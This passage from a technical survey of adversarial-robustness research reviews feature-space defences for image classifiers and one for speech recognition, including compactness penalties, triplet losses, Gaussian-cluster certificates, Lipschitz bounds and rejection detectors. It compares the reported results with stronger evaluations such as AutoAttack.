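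The entropy penalty could make a classifier harder to test because it encourages very confident predictions, which can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, as in the Max-Mahalanobis network. In the settings listed for their main experiments, Bui and colleagues used the penalty only for their smaller CIFAR-10 network, so testing that network with the DLR loss would be particularly useful.

### What the penalties added

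Bui and colleagues measured the effect of each penalty on MNIST, using 40 steps of PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.325:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training alone | 99.27% | 88.1% |
| With local compactness | 99.41% | 91.43% |
| With local and global compactness | 99.35% | 94.52% |
| With the boundary penalties as well | 99.36% | 94.96% |

Local and global compactness each added about three points, and the boundary penalties added less than half a point. Despite the warning about spreading, local compactness alone did no visible harm, presumably because cross-entropy by itself keeps the digit classes together well enough.

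The limit of 0.325 is slightly above the 0.3 used in training. At 0.3, the full method raised accuracy only from 94.15% to 96.55%, so part of the larger gain at 0.325 comes from better robustness to perturbations slightly larger than those used in training. The measured gain also depended on the attack's step size, and was 4.0 points with steps of 0.02 instead of 0.01.

On CIFAR-10, Bui and colleagues used 20 steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.031, about 8/255. The multi-targeted version tries each wrong class as a target and succeeds if any attempt works.

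| Network and training | Clean | PGD | Multi-targeted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, PGD training | 67.86% | 33.12% | 18.73% |
| Small network, with penalties | 69.09% | 37.67% | 22.58% |
| ResNet, PGD training | 78.84% | 44.08% | 41.20% |
| ResNet, with penalties | 78.43% | 44.72% | 41.43% |
| ResNet, TRADES | 83.27% | 37.52% | 35.05% |
| ResNet, TRADES with penalties | 82.02% | 40.17% | 37.70% |

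The penalties raised the small network's accuracy by about four points under either attack. On the ResNet, the gain over PGD training was 0.64 points under ordinary PGD and 0.23 points under the multi-targeted version, which is 23 of the 10,000 test images. Retraining from a different random start could easily produce a difference of this size.

With ordinary training, the small network overfitted badly, reaching 98% accuracy on the training images but only 75% on the test images. The penalties may have helped it mainly by limiting overfitting. That would explain why they did so little for the ResNet, where Bui and colleagues had already reduced overfitting by adjusting the learning rate.

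The penalties raised the accuracy of TRADES on the ResNet by 2.65 points, but from a low starting point. TRADES scored 37.52% here, whereas on the RobustBench leaderboard it has a robust accuracy of 53.08% under AutoAttack, a stronger test. Bui and colleagues attribute the weak result to the network architecture and the tuning of TRADES. Still, the penalties may not improve a well-tuned baseline.

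To check for gradient masking, Bui and colleagues also attacked the small network with BIM and MIM for 100 steps. BIM is essentially PGD without the random start, and MIM adds momentum to the steps. The defended network scored 36.85% under PGD, 36.82% under BIM and 36.96% under MIM. This agreement is weak evidence against gradient masking, because all three attacks follow the same kind of gradient and would fail together if it vanished. They report no test with a gradient-free attack or AutoAttack, and their method does not appear on RobustBench.

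### Classes as Gaussian clouds

The idea of combining local and global penalties is older. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold Adversarial Learning*, proposed Manifold Adversarial Training, which describes the features in the last hidden layer as a mixture of Gaussian distributions, one for each class. (The "manifold" here is the set of these mixtures, and has nothing to do with a generator or the manifold of natural images.) Each class $y$ has a mean $\mu_y$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_y$, which the method keeps updating from the features it sees. Training then raises the log-probability of each image's features under the Gaussian of its own class:

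$$\log \mathcal{N}(h(x) \mid \mu_y, \Sigma_y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(h(x)-\mu_y)^T \Sigma_y^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_y) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma_y| + \text{constant}$$

If $\Sigma_y$ is the identity matrix, this is centre loss with the sign reversed, as Zhang and colleagues point out. A learned covariance reduces the penalty for distance in directions where the class naturally varies. If 3s differ mainly in slant, for example, an unusually slanted 3 receives a smaller penalty than one that differs in some rarer way.

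For the local part, the method looks for the small change to an image that most alters its description by the mixture, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It then trains the network to reduce both this effect and the change in the predicted probabilities. The search doesn't need a label, so the method can also learn from unlabelled images. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, its error rate was 12.85%, compared with 14.82% for virtual adversarial training, an earlier method that smooths only the predictions.

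Manifold Adversarial Training also improved clean accuracy when all images had labels, reducing the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 6.76% with ordinary training to 4.40%. PGD training usually reduces clean accuracy. But Zhang and colleagues estimated each training perturbation with a single approximation step, so their network was trained on much weaker attacks than those used in PGD training.

The robustness tests used only FGSM and a similar attack with an $\ell_2$ limit. The method generally did best, although ordinary FGSM training beat it under FGSM on SVHN. These results are weak evidence of robustness because a network that resists FGSM may still fail under PGD.

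### Triplets

In *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019) first plotted the features of truck images that an attack had made the network classify as birds, to see where attacks move the features. In an ordinary network, the attacked trucks landed in the middle of the bird cluster. In an adversarially trained network, some stayed apart from the birds, but most still lay inside the cluster.

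To pull them back, Mao and colleagues use metric learning, which trains a network to place similar inputs close together. Each training example is a triplet made of an attacked image $x'$, a clean image $x_p$ of the same class and a clean image $x_n$ of another class. The penalty is

$$L_{\mathrm{trip}} = \max\big(0,\; D(h(x'), h(x_p)) - D(h(x'), h(x_n)) + \alpha\big)$$

where $D$ is one minus the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. The penalty is zero once the attacked image is closer to its own class than to the other class by at least the margin α.

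Suppose the features of the mottled 3 make an angle of 60° with those of a clean 3 and 45° with those of a clean 8. The distances are 0.50 and 0.29, and with a margin of 0.1 the penalty is 0.31. If training changes the angles to 30° and 60°, the distances become 0.13 and 0.50. The penalty falls to zero, and this triplet no longer affects the weights. Scaling up all the features equally doesn't change the angles, so the network can't reduce the penalty that way. A small extra penalty on the length of the feature vectors also discourages scaling them up.

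The choice of $x_n$ matters. A randomly chosen 8 usually lies far from the mottled 3, so the penalty is already zero and has no effect on training. Mao and colleagues instead use the nearest image of another class within a batch. With random choices, the CIFAR-10 network kept 45.55% accuracy under PGD with 20 restarts, hardly more than the 45.21% from adversarial training alone. With the nearest image, it kept 50.03%. Searching a batch of 250 images took about half a second per training step, and larger batches took longer without consistent improvement.

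Under the same type of attack, accuracy rose from 93.87% to 96.79% on MNIST, but only from 19.25% to 20.47% on Tiny ImageNet. Clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell by almost four points.

Mao and colleagues also measured whether the penalty separated attacked images from the wrong class. They divided the average distance between misclassified attacked images and the clean images of the predicted class by the average distance among those clean images. A higher ratio means better separation. Under attacks at the limits used in training, the triplet penalty raised the ratio from 1.31 to 1.85 on MNIST, but only from 1.05 to 1.09 on CIFAR-10, and left it at 0.99 on Tiny ImageNet. Robust accuracy on photographs therefore improved with little change in the ratio, so it is less clear that better separation caused the improvement.

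*Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training* (2019) also uses a triplet loss, but measures distance by the largest difference in any one output value instead of by an angle. It proposes the loss as an addition to existing defences. *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning* (2022) adds a second triplet for invariance attacks, which change an image so that a person sees a different class but the classifier keeps the old label. These attacks are a danger for methods that pull altered images towards their original class, because a 3 that has been changed into an 8 should leave the cluster of threes.

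### One cloud for all classes

A penalty can also shape the features without using classes. In *Towards Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Regularization*, Li, Min and colleagues assume that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold and try to push them back in feature space. Their classifier compresses each image into a short feature vector, or embedding. A discriminator learns to tell the embeddings of attacked images from random samples of a standard Gaussian distribution, while the classifier learns to make the two indistinguishable and to classify the attacked images correctly. The discriminator is not needed at test time.

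This penalty shapes all the embeddings together into one Gaussian cloud, but it doesn't determine where each image goes, so it enforces neither local nor global compactness. Only the classification loss keeps the classes apart. If an attack swapped the positions of a 3 and an 8, the overall distribution, and therefore the penalty, would not change.

Li and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 1,000 images per data set. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.03, their method reached 47.2% accuracy, against 35.6% for adversarial training. That is a large gain, but they trained both networks for only 30 epochs, and the baseline was well below the 44.04% that Croce and Hein measured for the network of Mądry and colleagues at a slightly higher limit. On MNIST, the method raised accuracy from 69.0% to 79.0%, but the older network of Mądry and colleagues reached 88.50%. The penalty clearly helped a weak baseline,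 but these tests don't show whether it would help a strong one.

Surprisingly, a version without adversarial training beat the version with it under strong PGD attacks on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues suggest that the embeddings are easier to regularise when the network doesn't also have to learn from attacked images. Gradient masking would also explain the result, and they give no AutoAttack figure for this version.

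### How much is left under AutoAttack?

AutoAttack gives a fairer comparison of several methods that use feature space during adversarial training. The table shows Croce and Hein's results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The numbers in a network's name give its depth and, for a WideResNet, how many times wider it is than a standard ResNet.

| Training | Network | Originally reported | PGD on cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
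|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% |
| Triplet loss | WideResNet-34-10 | 50.03% | 49.65% | 47.41% |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss | ResNet-32 | 55.0% | 57.07% | 43.48% |
| Feature scattering | WideResNet-28-10 | 60.6% | 64.42% | 36.64% |

The triplet loss of Mao and colleagues held up best. Its network has the same architecture as the plain one, so the comparison is reasonably fair. Under AutoAttack it was 3.4 points more accurate than the plain network, with clean accuracy about one point lower. Its lead was 4.8 points in the original tests and is 4.9 under PGD on cross-entropy, so about a third of the apparent benefit was specific to attacks that maximise the cross-entropy loss.

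Pang and colleagues combined their Max-Mahalanobis centre loss with adversarial training and reported 55.0% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack reduced this to 43.48%, slightly below plain adversarial training. The plain version used a much larger network, so the loss may have helped a little. But the same loss without adversarial training gave 0.00%, so almost all the robustness comes from adversarial training. The loss still masks gradients in the combined version, where PGD leaves 57.07% accuracy when run on cross-entropy but only 43.50% when run on the targeted DLR loss.

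Feature scattering, by Zhang and Wang, chooses its training attacks in feature space. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) explains that it alters a whole batch at once to maximise the optimal transport distance between the clean and attacked images, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. The trained network had a high clean accuracy of 89.98%, but AutoAttack cut its robust accuracy to 36.64%, well below that of plain adversarial training. ATLD also chose its training attacks in feature space and failed in a similar way.

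These attacks do not use the true label, but that alone can't explain the failures. TRADES also chooses attacks without the label, by maximising the change in the predicted probabilities, and it is one of the more robust methods of its time. A change in the predictions is at least related to the error that the defence should prevent, but an attack can move the features a long way without bringing them closer to a decision boundary.

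The three-point gain from triplets is also small compared with the gains from better training alone. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* stops adversarial training before the network overfits, and RobustBench lists its WideResNet-34-20 at 53.42%. Hypersphere embedding, which rescales features and class weights so that only the angles between them matter, reaches 53.74% with the same architecture. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, which mostly tunes ordinary settings such as weight decay, reaches 54.39%. These networks differ in other ways, but the ranking suggests that a feature-space method adds little to a well-tuned baseline.

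### A feature penalty for speech recognition

A recent defence for speech recognition also uses a feature penalty. Many organisations take a public model such as Whisper, train it further on their own recordings and keep the result private. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) show in *TransferBreaker* that this secrecy gives little protection. They computed attacks on the public base models and ran the private models on the altered audio. The attacks changed each audio sample by at most about 4.5% of the recording's average (root-mean-square) level. The average word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words relative to the words spoken, rose from 16.4% to 92.6%.

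TransferBreaker trains the private model on two kinds of attack. It computes one kind on the base model alone, and the other from a mixture of the gradients of both models. It also penalises the distance between the private model's features for attacked audio and the base model's features for clean audio:

$$L_{\mathrm{feat}} = \frac{1}{d}\, \big\| h_t(x+\delta) - h_b(x) \big\|_2^2$$

Here $h_t$ is the feature extractor of the private (target) model, $h_b$ is that of the base model, and $d$ is the number of values compared. The base model stays frozen throughout, which prevents the model in training from reducing the distance to zero by giving all audio the same features, as it could if it produced both feature vectors.

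The difference inside the penalty has two parts:

$$h_t(x+\delta) - h_b(x) = \underbrace{h_t(x+\delta) - h_t(x)}_{\text{movement caused by the attack}} + \underbrace{h_t(x) - h_b(x)}_{\text{drift during fine-tuning}}$$

The two models are identical at the start of training, so there is no drift and the penalty enforces only local compactness. Later, the penalty also keeps the private model's clean features close to those of the base model. Nafez and colleagues found that using the base model's clean features as the reference worked better than using the private model's own. The method has no global penalty because a transcript is a sequence of words, with no short list of classes to form clusters.

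The next table gives word error rates (lower is better) for a medium-sized Whisper model on Polish. In the last column, the attacker knows the defence and uses it to train a substitute for the private model, then computes the attack on that substitute.

| Training | Clean audio | Attack on base model | Attack on substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 12.9% | 44.0% | – |
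| Base-model attacks only | 11.0% | 22.4% | 57.6% |
| TransferBreaker without feature penalty | 12.8% | 28.4% | – |
| TransferBreaker | 12.0% | 24.2% | 44.1% |

The feature penalty lowered the error rate under base-model attacks from 28.4% to 24.2%. It helped in all nine combinations of language and model in this comparison, by 1.7 to 4.7 points. But most of the protection came from training on the attacks that the attacker would use. Training on base-model attacks alone, with no feature penalty, gave a lower error rate of 22.4%, but it did worse than the full method against the informed attacker.

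Attacks on the base model gave a word error rate of 27.8% with TransferBreaker and 42.8% with standard adversarial fine-tuning, averaged over all the languages and models. These results apply to an attacker who can't see or query the private model. Against the informed attacker, the error rate in the Polish example was still almost four times the rate on clean audio, and a white-box attacker would presumably do more damage.

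### The current leaderboard

A WideResNet-94-16 from 2024 has the best robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. The network is extremely large for such small images and was adversarially trained with 300 million synthetic images in addition to the 50,000 real ones. Its robust accuracy is almost 30 points higher than that of the network from Mądry and colleagues. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it in first place.

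Model size and training data both contribute to this progress. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* used images generated by a diffusion model, reaching 67.31% with a WideResNet-28-10 and 20 million images, and 70.69% with a WideResNet-70-16 and 50 million. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier scaling experiments in which robust accuracy levelled off near 90%. One reason is that some attacked images within the limit also fool people, so no classifier should be expected to keep their original label.

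The leaderboard may not show the latest progress, because all 98 robust models that Bunzel counted in this category in July 2026 were published between 2018 and 2024. Newer work on features continues elsewhere. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a component that strengthens some of a network's internal activations and weakens others. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under a combination of attacks by 4.99 points, with a modest loss of clean accuracy.

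An earlier add-on called MeanSparse shows why such gains need an adaptive test. It removes small deviations of the features from their average, on the theory that attacks depend on these deviations more than correct classification does. It raised the leading network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, the figure Bunzel gives for the most robust model on the leaderboard. An adaptive attack that approximates the gradient through the add-on cut this to 73.10%, slightly below the original 73.71%. On a second network, MeanSparse raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the adaptive attack cut it to 68.94%.

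## What do projection and clustering have in common?

Both defences map the input to a smaller space that contains a set of trusted points, then use the trusted point closest to the input to choose a label. They differ in that projection repairs an image before classification, while clustering shapes the classifier's own features.

In Defense-GAN, the smaller space is the latent space, and the trusted points are the images the generator can produce. The defence finds the generator image closest in pixels to the attacked 3 and passes that image to the classifier. In the Max-Mahalanobis network, the smaller space is the feature space, and the only trusted points are the ten class centres. The attacked 3 gets the label of the centre closest to its features.

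A projection defence still needs a classifier because a generated image, unlike a class centre, has no label. That classifier may mislabel the generated image, as the attacks on Defense-GAN showed. The conditional inversion of Alirezaei and Tasdizen lies between projection and clustering because it has a separate set of generated images for each class.

The table compares the main designs. Diffusion models fit the scheme only loosely, since they work at the full size of the image.

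| Design | Trusted points | Do labels define them? | Main work | What an attacker must defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection with a generator | Images the generator can produce | No | Test time | Projection and classifier together |
| Diffusion purification | Images the model finds probable | No | Test time | The same, plus random noise |
| Training on generated pairs | Images the generator can produce | No | Training | The classifier, in the MNIST version |
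| Feature clusters | Class centres or clusters | Yes | Training | The feature extractor |

### When does a cluster guarantee a label?

Suppose that all class centres lie at least $D$ apart, and that the features of an image lie within $r$ of their own centre. Suppose also that the feature extractor $h$ stretches distances by at most a factor $L$, known as its Lipschitz constant. A change δ to the image then moves the features by at most $L\|\delta\|$. After the change, the features are at most $r + L\|\delta\|$ from their own centre and at least $D - r - L\|\delta\|$ from any other. A classifier that picks the nearest centre is still right if the first distance is smaller than the second, which is certain when

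$$\|\delta\| < \frac{D/2 - r}{L}$$

The next table shows how this limit responds to different kinds of training.

| Situation | $D$ | $r$ | $L$ | Safe size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Each cluster shrunk to a point | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Less stretching | 10 | 1 | 5 | 0.8 |
| All features multiplied by ten | 100 | 10 | 200 | 0.2 |
| Loose clusters | 10 | 4.5 | 20 | 0.025 |

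Compactness helps a lot when the clusters almost touch. Tightening the loose clusters in the last row to a radius of 1 makes the safe change eight times larger. But shrinking the radius from 1 to 0 adds only another 25%, and any further gain requires a larger $D$ relative to $L$. This fits the collapse of the clean-image cluster defences under AutoAttack, since their losses shrink $r$ or enlarge $D$ but don't directly limit $L$.

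The formula also explains why Bui and colleagues needed two penalties. Global compactness affects $r$ and $D$, while local compactness affects the stretching, but only for attacks found during training.

A safe change of 0.2 is small for a photograph. The usual limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows an $\ell_2$ change of up to 1.74. With $D = 10$ and $r = 1$, $L$ would have to be below 2.3 for a change of that size to be safe.

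Training can't raise the limit indefinitely. If two images of different classes are a distance $s$ apart and each has features within $r$ of its class centre, their features are at least $D - 2r$ apart. So $L$ is at least $(D-2r)/s$, and the safe change is at most $s/2$. For a 3 and an 8 that are 3.5 apart, the safe change is at most 1.75.

Mustafa and colleagues' guarantee for their prototype conformity loss leads to the same formula. It requires the gap between classes to be more than 2λ, where λ is the greatest distance an attack can move the features. Here λ is at most $L\|\delta\|$ and the gap is at least $D - 2r$, so the guarantee holds when $D - 2r > 2L\|\delta\|$.

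Their condition is slightly weaker when clusters differ in size, because it shows only that some boundary could separate the classes. Suppose the centres are 10 apart, the threes reach 4 from their centre, and the eights all lie at theirs. The gap between the clusters is 6, so the condition allows a λ of 2. But an attack could move a three to a distance of 6 from its own centre and 4 from the other, and a nearest-centre rule would classify it as an eight.

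### Can training reduce the stretching?

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, tried to control $L$ directly. They use prototypes, which are example images that the network maps to feature space along with the input. The features can safely move by up to half the difference between their distances to the nearest wrong prototype and the nearest right one, which is $D/2 - r$ in the worst case above. They also prove the general step behind the formula: if a classifier tolerates changes of size $\varepsilon$ to the features, and the feature extractor stretches distances by at most $L$, the combined model tolerates changes of size $\varepsilon/L$ to the image.

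When the prototypes lie in pixel space, no network comes before them and $L$ is 1. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) shows how to efficiently compute the exact smallest adversarial change for such classifiers, as well as lower bounds on it. But pixel distance is a poor guide to the content of photographs, so Khan and colleagues add a network. During training, they add random noise to each image and penalise the network if the features move more than 0.032 times as far as the pixels.

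On MNIST the penalty worked fairly well. The prototype classifier kept about 53% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.20, while every network without the penalty fell to almost zero. The average $\ell_2$ change that the CW attack needed rose from 1.57 to 2.93.

On CIFAR-10 that average was 0.194 with or without the penalty. The network exceeded the stretch limit on 95% of the sampled pairs. A penalty ten times as heavy reduced this to 40%, but clean accuracy fell from 75.5% to 67.0%. Even meeting the limit might not help, because a network that stretches less also tends to bring the prototypes closer together, which is the reverse of the fourth row of the table.

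Random noise is also a poor test of the worst direction, which an attacker will look for. Khan and colleagues therefore call their results empirical and don't claim a certificate. They ran each attack with a single random start and left AutoAttack for future work.

The same reasoning applies to a purifier followed by a classifier. If the purifier shrinks every difference between inputs to a quarter of its size, the whole system tolerates changes four times as large as the classifier alone does. Yuezhang and Wei predicted DiffPure's accuracy this way, but they used the average shrinkage of random changes, so their prediction is not guaranteed to hold.

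The worst case for projection onto a generator's range follows from the limit of 2η + 2ε that Jalal and colleagues use. With a perfect generator, η is zero and the projected image lies at most 2ε from the original, so projection can at most double the attacker's change. With an imperfect generator, the 2η term remains however small the attack is. A tiny change can then switch the projection between two very different generated images if both are almost equally close to the input.

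### A purifier with quantised codes

*Variational Inference with Latent Space Quantization for Adversarial Resilience* (Kyatham, Mishra and colleagues, 2019) combines a generator with a limit on stretching. Its purifier is a VAE whose encoder compresses an image into 64 numbers. A fixed rule turns each number into a bit, +1 if it lies between −0.674 and 0.674 and −1 otherwise, and the decoder rebuilds the image from these bits. If an attack moves no number past a threshold, the bits and the rebuilt image stay the same.

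Training uses only clean images, with a penalty that keeps the encoder's stretch near 0.1. Quantisation blocks the gradient that the encoder needs to learn, so Kyatham and colleagues train two decoders. One receives a smooth approximation of the bits and passes a gradient back to the encoder. The other receives the real bits and is used at test time.

Quantisation removes any change that stays between two thresholds, but even a tiny change that crosses a threshold flips a bit. Kyatham and colleagues argue that flips are rare. They multiply a change of 0.3 by the stretch of 0.1 to get a shift of 0.03 in each number, which flips a given bit with a probability of 1.9%.

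This calculation understates the risk. The 0.3 is the limit for a single pixel, while the encoder's penalty concerns $\ell_2$ distance. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an $\ell_2$ distance of 8.4, 28 times as large. An attacker would also target the numbers closest to a threshold rather than shift them all equally.

Against attacks computed on the classifier alone, average accuracy on MNIST was 93.8%, compared with 91.5% for Defense-GAN. Kyatham and colleagues then attacked the purifier and classifier together, replacing the quantisation with a smooth function. Accuracy was 83.7% on MNIST and 57.4% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with the 55.2% and 39.4% they list for Defense-GAN.

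But their attack was single-step FGSM, so the true robust accuracy could be much lower. They also write that the missing gradient makes gradient-based attacks on the defence impossible. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had listed such operations among the causes of gradient masking.

### Rejecting inputs between the clusters

A defence can also use clusters to decide when to give no answer. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Latent Defence*, start with an adversarially trained classifier and attach small encoders to its early layers. Each encoder compresses the layer's output into a short vector, with 10 numbers for MNIST and 100 for SVHN. Training pulls the vectors of two images together if they share a class, and pushes them apart if they don't, until they are at least 1 apart:

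$$L_{\mathrm{con}} = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^2 & \text{same class} \\ \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\, 1-d)^2 & \text{different classes} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two vectors. A second loss measures whether the classifier can still recognise the image from the compressed version.

At test time, the defence finds the ten training images whose vectors are closest to the input's. If the classifier labels the input as an 8 but most of the neighbours are 3s, the defence rejects the input. The trusted points here are the training images, except those that the network misclassified after their features had passed through the encoder.

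In the next table, an attacked image counts as a success for the full defence if the classifier labels it correctly or the detector rejects it. The $\ell_\infty$ limits for PGD and the adaptive attack were 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on SVHN.

| Attack | MNIST, classifier alone | MNIST, full defence | SVHN, classifier alone | SVHN, full defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.20% | 97.56% | 22.59% | 79.69% |
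| CW | 11.73% | 96.10% | 3.24% | 99.41% |
| Adaptive | 92.65% | 95.62% | 28.89% | 51.32% |

The detector also rejected 2% of clean images on MNIST and 10% on SVHN. It caught CW images especially well, presumably because they lie just past the boundary, where the neighbours still have the old label.

Nearest-neighbour search has no gradient, so the adaptive attack first runs PGD until the classifier gives a wrong label, then moves the features towards that class's average in every encoder. On SVHN this cut the defence's success rate from 79.69% to 51.32%. The attack targets only the class that PGD reaches, and it stops on images where PGD fails. Trying every wrong class in turn, as Tramèr and colleagues did against the Max-Mahalanobis defence, might well lower the rate further.

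Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, prove a guarantee for detectors that reject every image near the boundary between classes. A limited change can't take an image from deep inside one class to deep inside another, so a successful attack has to end near the boundary, where the detector will reject it.

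In the starting example, with $D = 10$, $r = 1$ and $L = 20$, clean features are at least 8 closer to their own centre than to any other. Changing the image by 0.3 changes this gap by at most 2 × 20 × 0.3 = 12, so a misclassified image can be at most 4 closer to the wrong centre than to its own. Suppose the classifier rejects every input whose lead, meaning how much closer it is to the nearest centre than to the second nearest, is below 8. It then accepts all clean images inside the clusters and rejects every image misclassified because of a change smaller than 0.4. This limit is twice the safe size without rejection, although an attacker can still make the classifier reject an image.

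The guarantee requires a valid $L$, which is hard to obtain for an ordinary network. Zhang and colleagues estimate it separately for each input, and the guarantee fails for any input whose estimate is too low. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every adversarial example within the limit, but the proof covered only 62–82% of them. At an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, one detector also rejected 93.6% of clean images. Adversarial training of the classifier lowered that rejection rate to 32.2%, while the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks.

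### A certificate from Gaussian clusters

*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) derives a certificate, which is a radius around an image within which the predicted label provably stays the same. The certificate applies to clusters that need not be round or equally wide.

Both defences build on a theorem by Pal and colleagues. Under this theorem, a robust classifier exists if each class has a small region containing almost all its images, and few images of any class lie within 2ε of another class's region. The theorem gives no method for finding these regions. If each class follows a Gaussian distribution, the regions are ellipsoids, which one can estimate from the class's mean and covariance.

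The classifier first passes the image through a pretrained encoder to get a feature vector $z$. It then scores each class $i$ by

$$s_i(z) = -(z-\mu_i)^T\Sigma_i^{-1}(z-\mu_i) - \log\det\Sigma_i + 2\log\pi_i$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\Sigma_i$ are the mean and covariance of the class's features, and $\pi_i$ is its share of the data. The first term is a squared distance that counts for less in directions where the class varies a lot. The other two account for the size of the cluster and how common the class is. The class with the highest score wins.

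Let $m$ be the winner's lead over the second-highest score. If an attack moves the features by a distance $t$, the lead falls by at most $2ct + at^2$. Here $c$ measures how steeply the lead changes at $z$. The number $a$ is zero unless a rival cluster is wider than the winning one in some direction, which makes the boundary curve around the winner. Solving for the distance at which the lead could reach zero, and dividing by the encoder's stretch $L_x$ near the image, gives the certified radius:

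$$R(x) = \frac{m}{L_x\big(c + \sqrt{c^2 + a\,m}\big)}$$

If the clusters are round, equally wide and equally common, and all centres are $D$ apart, then $a$ is zero. The radius for features at distance $r$ from their centre is then at least $(D/2 - r)/L_x$, as in the simple formula.

Real features are never exactly Gaussian. Emmanouilidis and colleagues show that if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real features and the fitted mixture is at most κ, the certified share of the data falls by at most $\sqrt{\kappa/2}$ compared with the mixture. A divergence of 0.02 can lower this share by up to 10 percentage points, and at 2 the bound no longer guarantees anything. Keeping the divergence small is hard with the 128-number feature vectors used here. If the variance in every direction were 10% larger than in the fitted mixture, the divergence would be about 0.30 and the possible loss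 39 points. Every class passed a standard test of normality, but such a test doesn't measure the divergence.

The certified radius follows from the shape of the scores and the value of $L_x$, so it holds for any distribution of features, Gaussian or not. One can count the test images that get the right label and have a large enough radius. A poor Gaussian fit would lower that count, but the radii would still be correct.

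The weak point is $L_x$, which Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate with CLEVER. CLEVER measures the gradient at random points near the image and estimates the maximum statistically. If the estimate is too low, the radius is too large. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) shows that this can happen when a network masks its gradients, so CLEVER doesn't provide a true lower bound. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that BPDA removes this concern. But even with good gradients, CLEVER produces only a statistical estimate, so the reported "certified" accuracies are not proven.

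The encoder, FARE-4, is a version of CLIP that had already been adversarially fine-tuned, which probably explains much of its low stretch. Emmanouilidis and colleagues freeze it and train extra layers to form the clusters. One loss places each class near its own low-dimensional subspace, with the subspaces roughly at right angles to each other. Another makes each cluster equally wide in all directions, which partly counteracts the first.

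The next table compares their certified accuracy with the best earlier result they list for each limit.

| Data and $\ell_2$ limit | Gaussian clusters | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 78.2% | 60.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 45.7% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 31.1% | 42.2% |

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.14%, also higher than the earlier methods achieved. The largest gain, 18 points at a limit of 0.5, is impressive if the estimates of $L_x$ are sound. But the comparison favours the new method, because many of the earlier methods give a guarantee that doesn't require an estimate of $L_x$. They use randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the image.

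On ImageNet, the best earlier method, DensePure, uses a diffusion model and takes about 36 minutes per image. The Gaussian method takes 2.7 minutes, and ordinary randomised smoothing takes 3.0 minutes.

The certificate covers only $\ell_2$ changes, and Emmanouilidis and colleagues leave other kinds to future work. However, an $\ell_2$ certificate implies a weaker one for $\ell_\infty$. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 1.0 covers changes of up to 4.6/255 to every colour value, little more than half the usual limit. On ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius covers less than 1/255 per colour value.

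## Does the robustness carry over to other attacks?

Most papers report a defence's robust accuracy against one attack at one perturbation limit. Real attackers can search harder within that limit, exceed it, make a different kind of change (such as warping the image), or study the defence first. A defence may withstand some of these attacks and fail against others. The table sorts some of the earlier results by what changed between two tests of the same defence.

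| What changed | Defence and data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger optimiser, same limit | Prototype conformity, CIFAR-10 | 32.32% | 0.28% |
| Stronger optimiser, same limit | Triplet loss, CIFAR-10 | 50.03% | 47.41% |
| Larger limit | Robust Manifold Defense, MNIST | 96.26% | 95.21% |
| Larger limit | Local and global compactness, MNIST | 96.55% | 94.96% |
| Different kind of change (smooth) | DiffPure with majority vote, CIFAR-10 | 39.45% | about 3% |
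| Attacker who knows the defence | Deep Latent Defence, SVHN | 79.69% | 51.32% |

A stronger optimiser or a better-informed attacker finds errors that already existed within the stated limit on changes to the image. A larger limit or a different kind of change allows images that the defence's designers may never have considered.

Gradient masking can make a defence seem to generalise when it doesn't. Results at new perturbation limits or for new kinds of perturbation are therefore weak evidence that it generalises until someone has tested it against a strong optimisation-based attack at the original limit.

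### A bound based on variation

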